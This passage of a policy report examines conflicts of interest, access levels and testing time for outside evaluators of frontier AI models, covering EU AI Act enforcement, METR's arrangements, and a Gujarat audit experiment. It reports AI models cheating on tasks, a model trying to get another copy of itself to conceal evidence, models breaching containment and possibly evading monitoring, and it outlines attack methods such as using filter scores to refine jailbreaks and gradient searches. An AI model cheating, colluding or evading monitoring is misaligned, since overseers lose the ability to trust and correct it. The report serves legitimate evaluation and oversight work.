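The AI Office must consult the AI Board before using the investigative power described earlier, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can select experts through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, through public procurement, or directly from the AI Act's scientific panel. The regulation came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026). Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the developer to pay the experts.

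To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer under investigation, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. Earlier appointments by the Commission are another factor. The regulation doesn't explain why, but an expert who relies on the Commission for income might be reluctant to disappoint it. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and must stay independent throughout the appointment.

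This test is much more exact than the Code's, but it may be hard to apply because the people best able to break a frontier model have often worked with a developer recently. If a firm tested a Google model in March, that contract would count against it if the Commission investigated OpenAI in October. The regulation makes such contracts a factor to consider rather than banning them, so officials have some discretion. If they apply the 12-month rule strictly, they may be left with academics who have never seen a developer's internal systems, but if they are lenient, the rule will do little to prevent conflicts of interest.

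Members of the scientific panel face a stricter rule. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the requirement that members not be employed by a developer or have a contract with one during their two-year, renewable term. Their declarations of interest are public.

A developer can object to an appointed expert by submitting "reasoned observations". The Commission may end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert fails the legal criteria. The bar needs to be this high because a company would benefit from delaying an investigation with disputes over the experts. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

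The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92, and its enforcement so far has consisted of requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment, and says the panel contributed questions. Officials can test a model to check compliance only after finding the company's information insufficient, so an unsatisfactory answer could lead to the first appointment of outside experts.

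### Fees, repeat business and shares

When an evaluator is paid in advance, whatever the result, the pressure to please the client comes mostly from the prospect of further work. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its obligations, so an evaluator that specialises in frontier models has very few possible clients. If it earns equal shares of its income from six of them, offending one so badly that it leaves costs the evaluator a sixth of its income, and the other five may learn the reason.

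Shares can create a larger conflict than fees. If a tester who used to work for a developer still held $2 million of its stock, a damaging report that lowered the share price by 2% would cost her $40,000, which may be more than she earns from the whole assignment. The Code's definition applies to "a natural or legal person", so when the evaluator is a firm, it isn't clear whether an employee's personal holdings count. A declaration of interest from every member of the team would close that gap. The Commission's regulation requires one from each expert the Commission appoints, while the Code refers more loosely to "suitable conflict of interest policies".

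Movement of staff between developers and testers is harder to regulate because testing benefits from it. The same experts, in their statement introducing the chapter, praised the UK AI Security Institute for recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and urged the Commission to hire as aggressively. Someone who built a model's safeguards knows where to attack them, but she may also have friends on the team she is assessing or remain attached to methods she helped design. Movement from testers to developers is probably the more serious problem. A tester who hopes to join a developer next year, at a much higher salary, has a reason to avoid displeasing it now, and a declaration of current interests won't reveal that hope.

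Conflicts of interest will matter more if testers move into developers' offices. Martino Lena notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The AI Office plans a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators get the kind of access an employee has for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for that workshop mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards, and asks who could grade the evaluators. A cooling-off period would stop someone from assessing a former employer, or from joining a company just after assessing it. Rotation would limit how long one person works beside the same colleagues.

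### Free credits, goodwill and the evaluators' own policies

METR has one of the strictest funding policies in the field. The non-profit is funded mainly by donations and has taken no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This rule seems to have become stricter over time. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder described it as open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, excluding senior decision-makers, provided they made up less than half of its funding. The change was sensible because a laboratory's employees often own part of it, so their donations could create much the same dependence as money from the company.

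Even so, METR accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses. Tokens are the small units of text by which developers bill for the use of a model. Barnes wrote that several laboratories gave METR continuing free access for research even when it wasn't evaluating a particular model. If one of them withdrew this access, METR would have to spend donations on tokens or do less research. METR discloses the arrangement next to its statement about funding, but readers can't tell how large the benefit is, because "significant" might mean 5% of METR's costs or more than half.

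The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give the evaluators they accept free access to a model after its release. A company that owes credits to every accepted evaluator is much less able to use them to reward a friendly one. It can still reject a critic's next application, but it would have to do so under published criteria.

Testers depend on developers' goodwill for access as well as credits. An outside organisation can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it in, and the developer can decline next time without giving a reason. METR recognised this problem early. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and argues that evaluators need formal arrangements and commitments on access. Without a right to return, a tester has to consider that publishing an unwelcome finding could stop it from testing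 that company's models again.

METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. This promise is important because of METR's secrecy rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information on subjects such as laboratory relationships and funding into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models with an organisation that couldn't keep secrets, but outsiders have to trust METR to notice when a confidential fact is also a conflict of interest.

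Donations can also create conflicts of interest. METR reports receiving grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. The link is remote, and nothing suggests that it has affected METR's findings, but it shows how hard it is to find AI safety funding with no connection to the industry. Donors who give because they fear AI could instead reward alarming results, so refusing company money doesn't make an evaluator neutral.

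METR's public funders include the UK AI Security Institute, which also tests models. A small part of METR's income comes from a technical assistance contract with the AI Office. If the AI Office later scores evaluators for independence, it may have to score one of its own contractors.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes clear conflict-of-interest rules as part of its scientific integrity, and supports an evaluation sector modelled on larger, well-established industries. In many such industries, including financial auditing, the company under examination pays the examiner. This arrangement can fund far more testers than philanthropy does, but it works only if strong rules protect auditors who report bad news. Those industries developed such rules over decades, often after scandals, while AI evaluators have so far written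 most of their own.

### When the tester is a government

State institutes don't need developers' fees, but many need their cooperation. The Code's drafters pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute therefore depends on developers' goodwill, much as METR does, although companies may be more reluctant to offend a government.

The institute also belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for growing Britain's technology industry. In February 2025 the department changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security", and in the same announcement it publicised an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. This is not improper, but the department wants a company's investment and expertise while its testers look for risks in that company's product.

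The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a more openly commercial purpose. In June 2025 its parent, the Commerce Department, assigned it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology as well as to test models. That September it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority.

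The figures may well be right, and other researchers can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The doubt is about which evaluations get published. An agency that exists partly to promote American AI has an obvious reason to publish a harsh comparison with a Chinese rival, and less reason to publish an equally harsh comparison of two American companies. Readers can't tell from the published evaluations how many others there were.

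The European Commission relies less on developers' goodwill because Article 92 of the AI Act lets it demand access, even from a developer it has offended. But this power doesn't reduce the Commission's political conflict of interest, since it also wants Europe to have successful AI companies. If it ordered three evaluations of American models and none of Mistral's, the US government would certainly notice, even if there were good technical reasons for the choice. If the Commission published its reasons for choosing each model, outsiders could at least check them.

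### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over a mathematics benchmark, though not a case of red-teaming, shows how much damage an undisclosed sponsor can do. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians had written for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Around the same time Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

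A post on the forum LessWrong pointed out in January 2025 that many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known OpenAI was paying for the project. Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back for its own checks. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, wrote that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

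OpenAI may have kept that agreement. But readers had accepted the score partly because they believed an outside body had kept the answers away from the companies, and they now had to rely on an unwritten promise from the company that had announced the score. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the result was legitimate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation.

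In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result from December. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, Epoch used a newer set of problems, and OpenAI had probably allowed its model much more computing power. But after the earlier secrecy, many people thought the gap confirmed their suspicions. If Epoch had named its sponsor in November, the two scores would probably have started a technical discussion about testing conditions instead.

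Late disclosure would do more harm in red-teaming than it did for Epoch, which could at least use problems that OpenAI had never seen. A red team that reports finding no universal jailbreak has no comparable check, because its report can't prove how hard it tried. Readers have to trust the team's effort, and they have a reason to doubt it if they learn about a sponsor two months later.

### Stricter rules for auditors of online platforms

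The EU already imposes firmer terms on auditors of large online platforms and search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. The company chooses its auditor, just as a developer chooses its evaluators under the Code, but the Act sets tighter limits on whom it can choose and how it can pay them.

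An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. The Code has no equivalent rules, only the general requirement of independence.

The limit on other services would be the easiest to apply to AI. At present, a security firm could sell a developer an input filter and red-team the finished model a few months later, which would mean attacking its own product. A rule like Article 37's would make the firm choose between the two jobs. Rotation would have less effect for now. METR and Apollo Research are both less than ten years old, so a ten-year limit wouldn't yet have forced either to give up a client. A shorter limit could leave some risks without a tester, since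 only a few organisations can assess whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

The ban on contingent fees would need rewriting. It is meant to stop a company from paying more for a clean report, but it would also cover bug bounties, which pay only for a successful attack and so make the hunter try harder. A rule for red-teaming should therefore allow bounties but ban fees that rise when the tester finds less or that are paid only if the model is released.

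Article 37 doesn't address repeat business well, because a platform can rehire an auditor it is comfortable with nine times before the limit applies. Evidence of what happens when the client loses control of both the choice of auditor and the payment has to come from a very different industry.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on factory audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to get a yearly audit from a private firm. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported the readings to the regulator, but the plant chose and paid the auditor.

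The economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new system, each plant was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The economists took their own measurements at plants in both groups, so they could compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys.

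Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Many reported readings clustered just below the limit, which is hard to explain unless auditors were inventing or adjusting them. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully when the central fund paid them than when the plant did, so the improvement can't have come from bringing in more honest auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reductions were largest at the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator once it received accurate readings.

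The Gujarat auditors who worked under both systems were more or less truthful depending on who hired them, and this finding should apply to AI better than any other in the study. It suggests that evaluators' integrity, which they often cite to defend their independence, is a weak safeguard when a whole industry works on bad terms, even though many of them deserve to be believed.

The effect would probably be smaller in AI red-teaming. Gujarat's auditors were falsifying measurements on a large scale, and there is no evidence that AI red-teamers do anything comparable. Their conflicts of interest are more likely to lead them to skip some tests or word findings gently, so better terms would have less fraud to prevent. The experiment also tested its changes as a package, so it can't show what central payment would achieve without random assignment or repeat measurements. A government that copied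 only the cheapest part couldn't count on the same result.

Rechecking would be the hardest part to copy. A second engineer can measure a chimney's dust emissions again, but red-teaming produces no comparable measurement. A second team can confirm that a reported jailbreak works, which would expose an invented one, but a tester with a conflict of interest has a motive to miss weaknesses rather than invent them, and a miss may be honest. One could give a second team the same model for the same time and see what the first team overlooked. The first team would find it hard to excuse missing a universal jailbreak that the second found on its first morning, but a more obscure discovery in the third week might only show that the teams had different skills.

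Random assignment needs enough interchangeable testers, which Gujarat had and AI largely lacks. If only two firms can assess a particular biological risk, both will still worry about their reputation with developers, even if each job is assigned at random. Random assignment would also force developers to share some of their most valuable secrets with a firm they hadn't chosen. That objection is weaker in the EU, where the Commission can already send in experts whom the developer didn't pick. The Commission could choose testers at random from its standing list, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

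Gujarat's factories also faced a numerical limit, and the regulator could penalise or close a factory if an accurate reading showed it was over. AI developers mostly set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. Better terms could lead testers to report a model's weaknesses to officials more honestly, but someone would still have to decide how many weaknesses are acceptable.

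## What access and how much time do outside testers get?

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still miss a dangerous weakness if it sees too little of the model or has too little time. In several well-documented cases, outside testers could use an unreleased model for one to four weeks, mostly by sending it prompts and reading its replies. A few testers have recently had much more access, and in October 2026 Anthropic began giving one group access similar to an employee's.

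### From the public interface to internal documents

Testers with the least access use the public interface once the model is on sale. They face the complete product with its filters running, as an attacker would, but they can't tell whether the model is withholding an answer or can't produce one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on customers' usage may also leave testers with too few results for reliable statistics.

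Pre-release access gives testers much the same view while the developer can still repair the model or postpone its release. Testers connect their own software to the model through an API, a channel that lets one program send requests to another. If the safeguards stay on, though, a refusal is as hard to interpret as before.

Some developers therefore supply a version without safeguards. They may switch off the filters, provide a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse, or both. Testers can then measure what the model knows and identify which safeguard is blocking their requests. Suppose 100 requests for dangerous help all fail against the finished product, but 70 succeed once the filters are off. The model's own training was stopping only 30, so a flaw in the filters could let the other 70 through.

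Developers themselves use helpful-only versions of their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the company's test of how well a helpful-only variant could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was slightly less capable than the company's Claude Mythos 5.1. The ordinary model's refusals could have hidden some of that ability.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. Testers who can read the raw text can look for signs that the model recognised the test, cheated or held back on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming deliberately.

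Undetected cheating can greatly distort a result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate the length of the software tasks, in hours of human work, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement.

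Testers also benefit from seeing the filters' scores. Many filters are classifiers, separate models that rate each message for danger and block any that score above a set threshold. A customer learns only that a message was blocked, but a tester who sees that one wording scored 0.97 and another 0.91, against a threshold of 0.90, knows to develop the second, which is closer to getting through.

Developers can also give testers the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful reply once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the model's replies would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the tester already suspects that reply, they can use the probabilities to calculate its likelihood directly.

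Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model further on examples they choose. This can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed, even where no helpful-only version exists. It also shows what customers could do to the model if the developer lets them fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues consider the access especially valuable when customers can fine-tune.

Access to the weights lets testers read a model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing a prompt) and its gradients (which indicate how small changes would make a given output more or less likely). A program can follow the gradients towards an input that breaks the safeguards instead of trying inputs at random. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted such access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

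Testers can learn things from internal documents that they can't learn from the model's behaviour, such as what went into the training data, which attacks the company's own staff tried, and what incidents occurred during internal use. They still need access to the model, because even with the full training data they may struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) without looking at the model's internals.

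### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers who see only inputs and outputs can't examine a model thoroughly, because a language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Testers must guess which ones might cause trouble, and they often miss the inputs that trigger jailbreaks and backdoors.

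Black-box testing is much better at proving that a model has a weakness than at ruling one out. One successful jailbreak proves a flaw, but even after ten thousand failed attempts, any wider conclusion depends on assumptions about the prompts nobody tried. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to behave well on them without fixing the underlying flaw, which makes good results even weaker evidence that the model is safe.

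Testers with access to a model's internals can run gradient-based searches, which often produce attacks that look like gibberish and that a person would be very unlikely to write. Internals could also help to rule out a fault. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of conversations in which the model didn't seem to pander. The researchers acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are still imperfect.

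"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should also get "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, data and internal test results. Testers can then design checks that complement the developer's own and trace a problem to its source, which makes the developer more likely to fix the cause and not just the prompts that exposed it.

Attackers who can't see a closed model's weights can still develop these attacks on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. A test limited to hand-written prompts would therefore underestimate what outsiders can do.

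The objection is stronger against attacks that directly alter a model's internal activity, because no customer can do that. If such an attack succeeds, that doesn't prove a prompt could have the same effect. A failure is more informative, because the model has resisted a stronger attack than a customer could make.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Audits with this access test the system's actual behaviour, work whatever its internal design, and carry fewer risks than audits with deeper access. The article leaves open when auditors need more. Its position conflicts little with the argument of Casper and colleagues, who accept that human-written prompts are among the most effective attacks on language models. Black-box access may be enough to show that a safeguard fails, but a developer that wants to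 cite the absence of successful attacks as evidence of safety should have to offer testers more access.

### Can testers have deeper access without causing leaks?

Developers have good reasons to worry about deeper access. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters and train away its refusals. Access short of the weights carries risks too. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers can deduce parts of a model's design from its word probabilities, and that a malicious tester could use a helpful-only version for help with a cyberattack. A firm that works for several developers might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

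Attackers can also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, METR saw attackers probe its systems and try unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes neither incident compromised sensitive information, but it regarded both as near misses and spent more on security. It also limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename.

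Casper and colleagues argue that testers can study a model's internals without holding a copy of it. The developer could run the testers' analyses on its own servers and return the results through an API. Alternatively, testers could write their tests with complete access to a mock model and mock data, then submit them for the developer to run on the real model.

These interfaces need careful design because a tester could use some results to reconstruct the model's weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate the dispute. The adjudicator would need to be independent, or a developer could reject awkward requests just by citing security.

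Testers could also work at the developer's offices, on its machines. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit facilities. Contracts and professional rules can add protection, as they do in financial auditing. Developers already trust their employees with these secrets and regularly hire from one another, so Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to a competitor.

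Keeping the weights on the developer's servers during testing is a strong answer to the fear that they will be stolen, but it does less to protect what testers learn. A tester who discovers an unfixed universal jailbreak will still know it when she goes home, and a confidentiality agreement only lets the developer penalize her if she discloses it. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether developers could, without new laws, give visiting auditors the same incentives to keep secrets as employees have.

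Secure access also takes up the time of developers' staff, who have to set it up and supervise it, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, which would save the two sides from negotiating every test from scratch. They also caution that some privacy-protecting tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large models.

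### Graded access and the EU Code

Several proposals are meant to match the depth of access to the purpose of the test. AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question. That condition gives an evaluator grounds to refuse a job it can't do properly. But the standard doesn't specify what access is sufficient for each test, so a developer and an evaluator could still disagree.

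Charnock and colleagues try to fill that gap with three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters that testers can switch off | The system prompt, topics excluded from training, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
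| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Also tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the results |

Even the lowest access level in Charnock and colleagues' scheme requires more than the ordinary API with the safeguards on and the reasoning hidden. They think developers could already provide AL2, because they could manage its security risks with existing interfaces and contracts. AL3 is more experimental.

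The EU's Code of Practice expects "appropriate" access but doesn't list what that includes for each test. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the Code's "best practice", AL2 as its "state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative" methods. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code. But under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer releasing its most capable model would find it hard to argue that AL1 was enough.

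Part of this mapping is inferred. Under the Code, developers are expected to give outside evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues reason that evaluators should get the same access before release, since the costs and security risks are similar. This is sensible because the results are most useful while the developer can still change the model.

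Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams should get the model's specification and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, test sets and past results, where appropriate for the risk and the method. They should also have adequate staffing and computing budgets, but the appendix gives no figure for either. Its example of adequate time is at least 20 business days. Without a staffing figure, 20 days could mean 20 person-days of work by one tester or 200 by a team of ten.

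The Code applies the 20 days to "most" systemic risks and evaluation methods, so a developer can argue that a particular test needs less. Charnock and colleagues presume the figure covers the Code's main risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and methods including red-teaming. Because the wording refers to the risk and the method, it would be odd if a single 20-day period were enough for one small team to test four risks in turn, at five days each.

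### What developers have given testers in practice

METR has published more than most evaluators about the terms it works under. Much of its work doesn't involve trying to break the safeguards against misuse, but its accounts are good evidence of what developers will grant an outside group. The table also includes one case that Charnock and colleagues took from an Anthropic system card.

| Model | Outside tester | Access described | Time |
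|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | An earlier version of the model, with some context from OpenAI | From one week before release |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | The model and its reasoning, with answers to a checklist | From four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release access | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | The final version, a "railfree" version and raw reasoning | Not stated |
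| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR (2026) | API access | 10 business days |

Of the periods in the table, only GPT-5's four weeks could meet the Code's figure of 20 business days, and only if METR kept testing until the release. Anthropic, which has signed the Code, gave METR half that time for Claude Opus 5.5. This doesn't establish a breach, because the Code allows exceptions to that figure and other evaluators may have had longer. METR called its evaluation preliminary and confined it to the model's effect on AI research, so it offers no reassurance about biological weapons or jailbreaks.

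Information can be as useful as more days of testing. In the checklist for GPT-5, METR asked OpenAI about matters that could have made its results misleading, and the answers made METR more confident in those results. METR relied on similar answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI asserted that it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that its training hadn't directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. If the second assertion had been false, the model might have learned to make the reasoning METR read look harmless.

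A written assertion is better than none, because a company that lies in one clearly risks its reputation. But an evaluator with only an API can't check it. METR acknowledged the limits of this arrangement in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had told METR about incidents of misbehaviour inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught them. But if later models misbehaved less, it added, outsiders would need to know whether the models had improved or had learned to evade monitoring. METR said a traditional pre-release test couldn't answer this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

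Developers have begun to grant some of that access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see the models' raw reasoning. Testing internal models matters because staff may use a powerful model for months before customers can, and a test timed around the public release would miss that period. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a list of posts by METR.

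Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, but evaluators could see the evidence and tell the public what they concluded. Its stated aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

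METR reviewed Anthropic's work on very different terms in two of its reviews from that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and noted that they hadn't had the new level of access. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published 16 days later, the evaluators also had extensive non-public data.

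In the second review, METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public can't tell whether METR would have reached the same view from the report alone. Still, evaluators with the underlying data can notice what a company's summary underplays, instead of depending on the company's choice of evidence. The wider access also meant that readers couldn't see much of the evidence, because it was too sensitive for Anthropic to let METR publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

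### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing, a change that Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarised as a fall from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, drawing on the same report, said that evaluators sometimes had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless".

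When Obsolete, a publication that covers the AI industry, asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring and limiting severe risks. A policy can describe which tests a company intends to run, but it doesn't show how many days the testers had.

METR's account of GPT-4.5 makes the report more believable, because METR received that model a week before release, less than two months before the report appeared. On 16 April, five days after Semafor's summary, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists that evaluation as a partnership with the developer, which shows that OpenAI cooperated but not how long METR had to test the models.

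METR got four weeks with GPT-5 that summer, so the evidence doesn't show that tests have steadily become shorter. Days are also a crude measure of effort. Automated tests can try thousands of prompts overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 could have covered more than a week in 2023. But automation doesn't give experts more time to think about a surprising result. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong.

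### When the released model differs from the tested one

Testers often receive a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and the developer may keep training the model afterward. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a personal website's short summary of a Financial Times article, says that OpenAI often tested earlier versions rather than the final models.

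More training after the test can make the results wrong in either direction. It may remove a weakness the testers reported, in which case their report makes the released model look more dangerous than it is. It may also create a new weakness, or make an existing jailbreak more harmful because the model can now give more accurate information. A jailbreak that got a muddled, useless recipe from the checkpoint could get a working one from the finished model.

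A model's safeguards can change even if its name and weights don't. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks while the company works to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters block. If testers found no way through those filters, their result would apply to the wider margin, and some of the attacks that failed might succeed once Anthropic narrows it.

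Longer tests can make the tested model differ more from the released one. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change considerably during the 20 business days before release. Testers can avoid this by waiting for the final version, but a developer in a hurry may then give them only a few days. The American framework's window of up to 30 days before release has the same problem if the model is unfinished when the window opens.

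The best compromise is probably to test an early version at length and then test the final one, with its real safeguards, for a shorter period. Testers should begin the second round by repeating every attack that worked in the first. If 45 of 50 no longer work, the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or may only have blocked those 45 wordings, so testers need enough time to try variations. They also need to try some new attacks, because repeating old ones can't reveal a weakness that appeared later.

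OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the railfree version, which removed most of the doubt about whether METR had tested the right model. Later changes to filters or instructions could still outdate the findings. A report can limit confusion by identifying the exact version, the safeguards in force and the dates of testing. Charnock and colleagues also recommend keeping the tested version available after a newer one replaces it, so that other researchers can repeat the work. If a second team then fails to reproduce a jailbreak, it can check whether the developer fixed the model or the first team made a mistake.

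## Who decides what is tested and what is published?

The developer makes or approves most of the decisions between the signing of a contract and the publication of a report. These include which risks testers examine, which methods they may use and what counts as a successful attack. Later decisions involve applying the confidentiality terms, reviewing the testers' draft and summarising the findings in the system card, the developer's report on a new model.

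### Risks, methods and the meaning of success

OpenAI writes that the key aspects of its external red-teaming campaigns are defining the scope, selecting the testers, deciding which models they can use and setting the format of their final reports. The format can limit what testers report. If a form has space only for a prompt and a severity rating, a tester has nowhere to write that the same weakness probably affects other topics.

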